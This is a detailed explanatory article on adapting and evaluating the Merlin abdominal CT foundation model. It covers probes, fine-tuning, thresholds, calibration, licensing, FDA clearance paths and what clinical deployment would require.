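Training a linear probe takes little compute because Merlin only has to process each scan once. The embeddings for all 25,494 public scans would take up about 209 MB, and an ordinary laptop can train a single layer on them.

In the liver study, a probe trained on about 500 patients raised accuracy on the three cancers by 19 percentage points, to about 65%. Yamagishi and colleagues rescaled each of the 2,048 numbers to a common range and penalized large weights, which stops the probe from memorizing a small training set. They chose the penalty's strength using only the training patients.

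The probe still misclassified 44 of the 421 cancers as hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. It may also have used shortcuts, such as signs of the patient's sex. These would help to identify the 115 patients whose cancer had spread from the breast, since nearly all such patients are women.

Sometimes the unchanged encoder doesn't provide enough information. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) reports a test of a CT encoder other than Merlin's on kidney abnormalities. The best linear probe had an AUROC of 0.605, and fine-tuning the whole network raised it to 0.840. If a probe does badly on a small or local finding, fine-tuning is worth trying.

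Other options fall between the two. *Anatomy Contextualized Adaptation of CT Foundation Models* covers methods that train a small network on top of stored embeddings. Another is LoRA, which the Stanford team used on its language model.

The Taiwanese researchers compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on 2,124 scans. They trained Merlin to match scans to their hospital's reports, and used the cancer labels only for validation and testing. The reports were free text, so the researchers first used a language model to split them into Merlin's sections.

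| Method | Share of weights trained | AUROC | F1 | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | About 1% | 0.79 | 0.70 | Needed more training steps, but kept more of its ability on an outside task |
| Full fine-tuning | All | 0.82 | 0.71 | Learned fast, then overfitted within a few epochs |

Both versions improved on the original Merlin. But supervised systems for the same cancer average an AUROC of 0.95, according to a review the researchers cite, so a hospital that has labels should train on them. The researchers also had to train the final layers that produce the embeddings, because the model adapted poorly when those layers stayed fixed. The starting temperature in the contrastive loss had a significant effect, so several values are worth trying.

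Detailed labels can make full fine-tuning much more effective. In the comparison that lists Merlin's memory use, researchers fine-tuned several models on scans with outlined organs and tumors. On scans from their own hospital, Merlin detected 85.5% of pancreatic cancers and correctly identified 87.9% of patients without one. The outlines mark where each tumor is, so the network doesn't have to work that out from a single yes-or-no label for a scan of eight million voxels.

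The Stanford team's tests on the 30 findings suggest that more labels don't guarantee fine-tuning will outperform the probe. It makes sense to keep the probe as a baseline and use validation scans to choose between the two.

### Setting a cut-off

Whatever the method, the hospital needs to choose a cut-off using its own scans. Suppose it wants to catch 90% of cases and has 50 positive scans for validation. It ranks them by score and sets the cut-off just below the 45th highest. It then counts the false alarms among the negative scans and decides whether the staff can handle that many.

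With 50 positive scans, the true share of cases caught could be from about 79% to 96%. The hospital should therefore check the cut-off on a second group of patients whose scans were not used to choose it.

If the scores are reliable probabilities, the hospital can instead set the cut-off by the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability of disease, M the cost of missing a case and F the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the scan has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and not flagging it has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is better when

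p > F / (F + M)

If missing a case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should flag every scan with a probability above 1/20, or 5%.

### Checking calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the disease occurs. To check this, a hospital can group its scans by score and count the real cases in each group. If 200 scans have scores of about 0.30 and only 30 of those patients have the disease, the true rate is 15%, half the predicted rate.

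Part of the error often comes from a difference in how common the disease is. If that is the only difference, the hospital can correct the odds, p/(1 − p):

Corrected odds = model's odds × (local odds of disease / odds in the training data)

The training data for five-year cardiovascular disease had 136 positive and 504 negative examples, so the odds were 0.27. At a hospital where 10% of patients develop the disease, the odds are 0.11. A score of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.43, which the correction lowers to 0.18, or a probability of 15%.

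Probes need a larger correction if they were trained with equal total weight on positive and negative examples. Developers often weight examples this way when a condition is rare, and Blankemeier and colleagues did so for their chest probes. The resulting scores reflect a population in which half of all patients have the disease. If only 5% have it, a score of 0.50 means a probability of about 5%.

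With enough local cases, a hospital can fit the correction directly. This usually involves training a logistic regression with the model's score as its only input, then checking the result on other patients. The correction normally leaves the AUROC unchanged.

### MerlinPlus and ACT

MerlinPlus, by Bassi and colleagues, adds outlines of 44 structures to the public scans, including the main abdominal organs, the eight segments of the liver, the head, body and tail of the pancreas, and many blood vessels. AI models trained on more than 14,000 scans at Johns Hopkins University drew the outlines, so researchers should check a sample before treating them as correct. According to the page, all 25,494 scans have outlines, but the numbering in the download script stops at 25,456, so a few may be missing.

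The outlines help train tumor detectors from reports. If a report mentions a tumor in the head of the pancreas, the outline shows which part of the scan to search. Researchers could also use the outlines to crop scans around an organ, or to find scans that cut off an organ.

ACT, the model that Wu and colleagues compared with Merlin at Penn Medicine, processes 160 slices separately and then combines them. According to Hugging Face's *ACT volume-report model*, it was trained on scans from 38,317 patients in the Merlin dataset and CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans.

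ACT's training set has 38,317 patients, exactly the sum of the 18,317 in the released Merlin dataset and the 20,000 in CT-RATE's training group. ACT therefore seems to have trained on all of Merlin's public scans, including the test set. If so, comparing ACT with Merlin on that test set would be unfair.

### Privacy and commercial use

Some patients may still be recognizable after de-identification. For example, someone who knows that a patient had a rare combination of operations could search the reports for it. Stanford also can't recall downloaded copies, which is one reason for requiring users to accept terms first.

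Pasting the reports into an online chatbot to extract labels sends them to another company, so users need to check the data terms first. The Taiwanese team split its hospital's reports with Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run locally. Generated text can spread too. For example, Jolia's developers shared draft reports through a discussion on Hugging Face, with one file for each study ID.

For a company, the limits depend on which parts it uses. Suppose a startup wants to sell a gallstone detector. It can build on Merlin's weights under the MIT license and train a probe on scans a partner hospital lets it use. If it trains the probe on the public Merlin scans instead, it needs Stanford's commercial license. ACT would be a poor starting point because its developers released it for academic research and warn that the source datasets' terms still apply to their data.

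## What it would take to use Merlin in patient care

As of December 2026, Merlin is a research model, with no announced FDA clearance, trial on live patients or product built on it. Its MIT license lets companies sell software that contains the weights, but they would need FDA authorization to market that software in the US for diagnosing or prioritizing patients.

### The authors' company

Three of Merlin's authors, Louis Blankemeier, Zhihong Chen and Akshay Chaudhari, founded Cognita Imaging, according to the trade news site DOTmed. Blankemeier is its chief executive. Radiology Partners, the largest radiology practice in the US, bought Cognita in a deal announced in November 2025. The price was $80 million, according to a Radiology Business headline.

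On 4 March 2026, the day *Nature* published Merlin, Mosaic Clinical Technologies announced that FDA had given Cognita's chest X-ray model a Breakthrough Device Designation. Mosaic, a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, owns Cognita. The designation gives a company closer and faster contact with FDA, but not permission to sell the device. The model drafts findings for a radiologist to review and was still investigational at the time. Cognita is also developing CT models, but the announcement doesn't connect them with Merlin.

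The acknowledgments in the final preprint cover research funding and don't mention Cognita, but *Nature* prints authors' financial interests in a separate statement. The authors connected to Cognita could profit from general-purpose models that read scans. That doesn't make the Merlin results wrong, but it is one more reason to give weight to tests by other groups.

### What FDA clears

The FDA reviews a device for an intended use, the purpose the maker offers it for. The maker must also write indications for use, which name the conditions, patients and setting the device is for. The FDA's decision covers only those indications.

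Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) path. The maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. In *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) reports that FDA has authorized about 1,600 AI devices, up from 882 in May 2024, and attributes the 510(k) path's popularity to its streamlined process.

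If a device has no suitable predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo path. FDA then creates a new category, and makers of later devices can use the first one as their predicate. FDA authorized ArteraAI Prostate, which analyzes images of tissue slides, through this path in July 2025, according to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026). The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence.

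According to NIH, Merlin's researchers hope to use precedent to win approval for simpler tasks soon, and plan to refine the model for harder ones such as report writing. The first step would probably be an FDA 510(k) submission for one narrow use.

### Why 752 tasks don't fit one claim

Blankemeier and colleagues imagine that while a radiologist reads a single scan, Merlin would draft the report, list common findings, pull up similar earlier patients, estimate the risk of future disease and suggest billing codes. The FDA would treat most of these as separate claims about what Merlin does.

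| What Merlin does | Claim a company might make | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes findings | Flags an urgent condition so that someone reads the scan sooner | Several cleared triage devices |
| Outlines organs | Draws or measures an organ for a doctor to check | Established outlining software |
| Predicts five-year disease | Estimates the risk of a named disease | A cleared breast cancer risk tool |
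| Writes reports | Drafts text for a radiologist to edit | Breakthrough designations |
| Predicts diagnosis codes | Suggests codes for billing | Probably not a medical device if used only for billing |

Errors on different tasks also cause different harms. A missed case of appendicitis can become life-threatening within days, while a wrong billing code may lead to a rejected insurance claim. An average over hundreds of tasks can't show that either error is rare enough.

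Most of the 692 phenotypes would make poor medical claims. One of them, for example, is abdominal pain, which patients can already report to their doctor.

### The closest precedent

On 7 January 2026, the FDA cleared Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage: CARE Multi-triage CT Body. It flags 11 findings: diverticulitis, abscess, appendicitis, bowel damaged by poor blood supply or with gas in its wall, obstructing kidney stones, small and large bowel obstruction, injuries to the spleen, liver and kidneys, and pelvic fracture. In *FDA Clears CT-Based AI Triage Platform from Aidoc*, Hall (2026) gives a total of 14 indications, including three cleared earlier.

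The summary published by FDA (2026) describes a narrow claim. The software sends an alert with a low-quality preview image, labeled as unfit for diagnosis. Doctors still have to view the full scan, and the software doesn't move any scan down the list.

Aidoc's predicate was its own tool for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. A torn artery and an inflamed appendix are very different medically, but both need quick attention, and both tools do the same job of sending an alert. Aidoc fine-tuned both tools from a foundation model and locked them, so their weights don't change during use. Merlin's researchers seem to have this kind of precedent in mind.

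For each finding, Aidoc tested the software on 280 scans from six US sites, about half of them positive. Three senior radiologists judged whether each scan was positive. Aidoc had set goals beforehand of an AUROC above 0.95 and more than 80% for both sensitivity and specificity (the share of negative scans left unflagged). The software met these goals for all 11 findings, with AUROCs from 0.974 to 1.00.

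For appendicitis, Aidoc's AUROC was 0.995, while zero-shot Merlin's was 0.534 at Penn Medicine. The scans and labels differed, and Aidoc had trained on labeled examples, so the gap is weak evidence about which underlying model is better. But it shows that Merlin, when used with text prompts alone, is far from the standard a triage product has met.

The test set was also more varied than Merlin's training data. Canon and Philips scanners each supplied about a fifth to a quarter of the scans for every finding, and roughly half or more of the scans had slices between 2.5 and 5 mm thick. The approved use includes scans without contrast dye. A company that wanted approval for the same use of Merlin would need to collect many scans of kinds that were rare or absent in its training data.

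### How false alarms add up

Even a very accurate detector produces false alarms. Aidoc's appendicitis detector had a sensitivity of 97.9% and a specificity of 97.8%. Among 1,000 scans with 20 cases of appendicitis, it would catch about 20 cases and raise about 22 false alarms.

Each added finding brings more false flags. If the 11 detectors made mistakes independently and each kept its specificity from the test, 24% of scans with none of the findings would get at least one false flag. With 30 findings at 97% specificity each, the share would be 1 − 0.97³⁰, or 60%. Real mistakes probably cluster on the same difficult scans, which would lower these figures. But a hospital that switched on all of Merlin's findings could easily have flags on most of its scans, and the flags would then no longer help anyone decide which scans to read first.

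### Other products built on foundation models

The table lists abdominal triage tools and other devices linked to foundation models.

| Date | Device | What FDA cleared |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Aidoc rib fracture tool | Triage for one finding |
| May 2025 | Aidoc aortic dissection tool | Triage for one finding |
| November 2025 | a2z-Unified-Triage | Triage for seven abdominal findings |
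| January 2026 | Aidoc CARE Multi-triage CT Body | Triage for 11 findings |
| February 2026 | A second Aidoc multi-triage tool | Triage for four findings, including large aortic aneurysm |
| September 2026 | a2z-Abdo-Triage | Triage for ten abdominal findings |
| September 2026 | DeepHealth Chest XRay | Detecting and locating abnormalities on chest X-rays |
| November 2026 | a2z-Omni-Triage | Triage for nine findings |

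The dates up to February 2026 come from Innolitics. AuntMinnie's *a2z Radiology AI nabs U.S. FDA clearance for CT device* describes the first a2z product. Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology AI Expands Abdomen-Pelvis CT Triage Portfolio* (2026) describes the second. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) covers the X-ray tool, which DeepHealth built on a foundation model.

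Innolitics counted 14 cleared devices linked to foundation models by 1 May 2026, but only two of their FDA summaries used the term, both for Aidoc products. Innolitics inferred eight of the others from press releases, research papers or the number of conditions a product covers. One of these eight is a2z-Unified-Triage, so it may or may not contain a foundation model. The FDA cleared the other two a2z tools after the count. The count also includes Paige Prostate, cleared in 2021, which Innolitics itself says runs on an older design. Innolitics sells regulatory advice to makers of such devices, so it has a reason to present the trend as strong.

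Innolitics believes makers describe new designs in familiar terms to make equivalence easier to show. That seems plausible, and it would mean that using a foundation model neither helps nor hurts a product much, since FDA judges the claim and the test results.

The a2z products show how a company can use broad software within these rules. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-founder of a2z and a Harvard professor, argues that software should look for more than one finding because nobody reads a scan one finding at a time. The company's 26 findings still went through FDA review in three devices over a year, each finding with its own definition and performance test, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026).

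### Which of Merlin's tasks could go first

The findings Merlin detects best are a poor match for these triage precedents. It recognizes an enlarged spleen or a missing gallbladder well, but neither usually needs attention within minutes. At Penn Medicine, it performed close to chance on findings that do need such quick attention, such as appendicitis, bowel obstruction and free air.

Two of the findings Merlin detects better have a close precedent at the FDA, which cleared a2z-Omni-Triage for moderate or large fluid around the lungs and for aortic aneurysms of 5 cm or more. Merlin did fairly well on both at Penn without training on labels, in a test that set no minimum size. A company could fine-tune Merlin to detect the larger cases, which should be easier. The company would need some advantage in price or performance over the products already on the market.

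The company would also take on duties that a university lab doesn't have when it shares weights online. FDA's letter to Aidoc lists registration, truthful labeling, a quality system that documents every design change, and reporting of harm linked to the device. Aidoc also described its protections against cyberattacks, including an inventory of all software components.

### Updates and generated reports

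A hospital AI tool needs updates as scanners and patients change. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can describe planned updates in its original application and, if FDA accepts the plan, carry them out without a new application for each one. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that this option is available for 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval submissions.

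For example, a company could plan to retrain a Merlin-based aneurysm detector on Canon scans and state in advance which test the new version must pass. Adding appendicitis detection would be a new indication and would probably need a new application. FDA has not yet finished its broader guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. The final version is on FDA's B-list of lower-priority guidance topics.

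Regulation of AI report writing is less settled. On 18 August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to assess their risk, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, which represents device makers among others, supports this approach but wants refinements.

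Merlin's report generator would operate with little independence if a radiologist read the whole scan and corrected every draft. Its errors could still be serious. For example, a draft that leaves out free air might delay emergency surgery. The generator would become more independent in practice if busy radiologists began to sign drafts after a quick look.

Other companies are further along with chest X-rays. Besides Cognita, Aidoc has a Breakthrough designation for a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). FDA gave Harrison.ai the same designation in November, as announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). If FDA clears a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports, that could set a helpful precedent for Merlin, but an abdominal CT report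 covers far more organs. Merlin's drafts also currently contain more errors than a blank report would.

### From old scans to live patients

All the data in the Merlin paper is retrospective, meaning that the team ran the model on scans radiologists had already read. Aidoc also tested its tool retrospectively for FDA clearance, without any radiologist using it. Clearance therefore shows that a triage tool detects the conditions it is meant to detect, but a hospital also needs to know whether using it benefits patients.

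| Stage | Question | What the Merlin paper supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | How many cases does the tool miss, and how many false alarms does it give, at the setting doctors will use? | A built-in cut-off for findings, but no setting chosen for clinical use |
| Silent run | Does it work on live scans before anyone sees its output? | Nothing |
| Reader study | Do radiologists do better with it? | Nothing |
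| Prospective trial | Do patients get better or faster care? | Nothing |
| Monitoring | Does it keep working? | Nothing |

Aidoc tested five thresholds for every finding. For appendicitis, the most sensitive threshold caught 99.3% of cases with a specificity of 88.5%, and the strictest caught 96.5% with no false alarms among 139 negative scans. A hospital would have to calibrate Merlin on local scans before it could choose between thresholds in this way.

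In a silent run, the software processes every new scan but nobody acts on the results. This reveals problems that don't show up in a cleaned-up test set, such as the hospital's system sending the wrong series or sending it an hour late. A hospital with 100 abdominal scans a day would need 25 days to collect 50 cases of a condition found in 2% of patients, and 250 days if the condition is found in 0.2%.

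A reader study tests the radiologist and the tool together, because a radiologist may dismiss a correct flag or search less carefully when no flag appears. RADAR's developers have run such a study, but nobody has published one for Merlin. Cognita reports that its chest X-ray model improved detection of certain findings by "up to 16% - 65%" and average reading efficiency by 18%. These results are preliminary and internal, and reporting only certain findings can make the average improvement look larger than it is.

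A prospective trial follows patients from the scan onwards. A trial of triage has to measure delays for every patient, since moving one scan forward pushes others back. Suppose eight scans are waiting and each takes 15 minutes to read. If the software moves the last one to the front, that patient waits 105 minutes less and the other seven each wait 15 minutes more, so the total wait is the same. Patients benefit only if the flagged scan is more urgent than the rest, so each false flag does a little harm.

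The hospital could switch the tool on for randomly chosen days and compare the time from scan to treatment for urgent cases, the time to a report for all other patients, and the number of missed diagnoses.

After launch, a hospital can detect some problems by counting the scans the tool flags each week. If a tool normally flags 4% of 700 scans a week, or 28, chance will rarely take the count below 13 or above 43. A count of 60 could result from a new scanner, a software fault or a real change in patients. Missed cases don't appear in this count, so someone also has to compare a sample of unflagged scans with the final reports. A Stanford Radiology lab and Radiology Partners have announced a partnership to develop methods for this kind of continuous monitoring.

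### Risks that nobody asked about

Merlin's five-year disease predictions should be considered separately because patients have the scan for another reason. A person with abdominal pain expects to learn what is causing it, not their risk of future kidney disease.

The usual argument for opportunistic screening also applies to giving the estimate, since the scan already exists and contains information that radiologists rarely report. The FDA has also accepted risk prediction from images for one disease, breast cancer. In November 2026, DeepHealth announced a 510(k) clearance for Mammo Risk, which uses a 3D mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over three, four and five years, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026).

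But a woman who has a mammogram is there to be checked for breast cancer, and the clinic already has ways to follow up. Merlin would give up to six unrelated results to patients who may never see the same doctor again. More than a third of Stanford's patients had their scans through the emergency department. The emergency doctor may have sent the patient home before anyone looks at a diabetes score, the radiologist usually doesn't know the patient, and the family doctor didn't order the scan. A hospital would need to make one person responsible for contacting the patient and checking that the follow-up happens. Otherwise, nobody may act on the score, and the patient may read it online without any explanation.

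The value of each result also depends on the next test.

| Disease | Usual next step | What Merlin's score could add |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | Repeated blood pressure readings | Little, since hospitals already measure blood pressure |
| Diabetes | Blood test for sugar control | Little if the hospital has recent results |
| Chronic kidney disease | Blood and urine tests | A prompt to repeat tests after the patient recovers |
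| Ischemic heart disease and cardiovascular disease | Blood pressure, cholesterol and a standard risk score | Possibly a reason to check sooner |
| Osteoporosis | Bone density scan | A way to find people who have never had one |

Osteoporosis seems the best disease to start with. It is the one Merlin predicted best, and because a bone density scan usually needs a separate appointment, it is useful to choose whom to invite for one. A hospital should still compare Merlin with software that measures bone density directly from the CT.

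False alarms cause worry, appointments and sometimes further tests that carry risks. If Merlin flagged 349 in 1,000 people for each of the six diseases, as it did at the balanced cut-off in the earlier example, and the flags were independent, 92% of people would get at least one flag. The true share would be lower because the same older patients would get several flags, but still too high for routine use. It would help to use a stricter cut-off, ask patients beforehand whether they want such results, and withhold any results that lead to no useful action.

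Payment is another obstacle. The American Medical Association has created a billing code for image-based breast cancer risk tools, starting on 1 January 2027, but it is a tracking code, meant for counting how often doctors use the tools and gathering evidence. It doesn't guarantee payment. AuntMinnie, citing Aidoc's announcement, reports that Medicare pays extra for Aidoc's body CT triage tool in eligible inpatient cases for three years from October 2026. That payment is for flagging urgent conditions in hospital, so it wouldn't cover a Merlin risk score or the phone calls and bone scans that follow one.

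### Would it relieve the radiologist shortage?

Blankemeier and colleagues present Merlin partly as an answer to a shortage of radiologists. They report that medical imaging is growing by 6% a year, a rate that would double the number of exams in about 12 years, while the number of training posts has hardly grown. The United States has about 32,000 active radiologists, and one professional job board listed more than 1,800 openings in May 2024. The paper cites a projected shortage of more than 19,000 radiologists by 2036.

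The time patients wait for an outpatient scan to be read more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, according to a Neiman Health Policy Institute study cited by Imaging Technology News. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and chief medical AI officer at Mosaic, describes a "capacity crisis in radiology". Michael Moritz, a doctor and chief medical information officer at a2z, points out that on a busy shift, even a CT ordered as routine can turn out to be urgent. Both work for companies that sell AI tools, but the study's figures support their account of the problem.

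Whether Merlin would help depends on what it is used for. The cleared triage tools change the order in which radiologists read scans, which can make an urgent diagnosis faster. They don't save reading time, because the radiologist still has to read every image, and each false flag adds a little reading time. Risk scores would also add work, since someone has to explain them and arrange tests.

Drafting reports could save time, but it is Merlin's weakest task. Its drafts average 6.5 significant errors. If a draft saves a radiologist three minutes of dictation and each error takes 30 seconds to find and fix, the corrections take more time than the draft saves. Even the 18% gain that Cognita reports for its own chest X-ray model would offset less than three years of growth at 6%.
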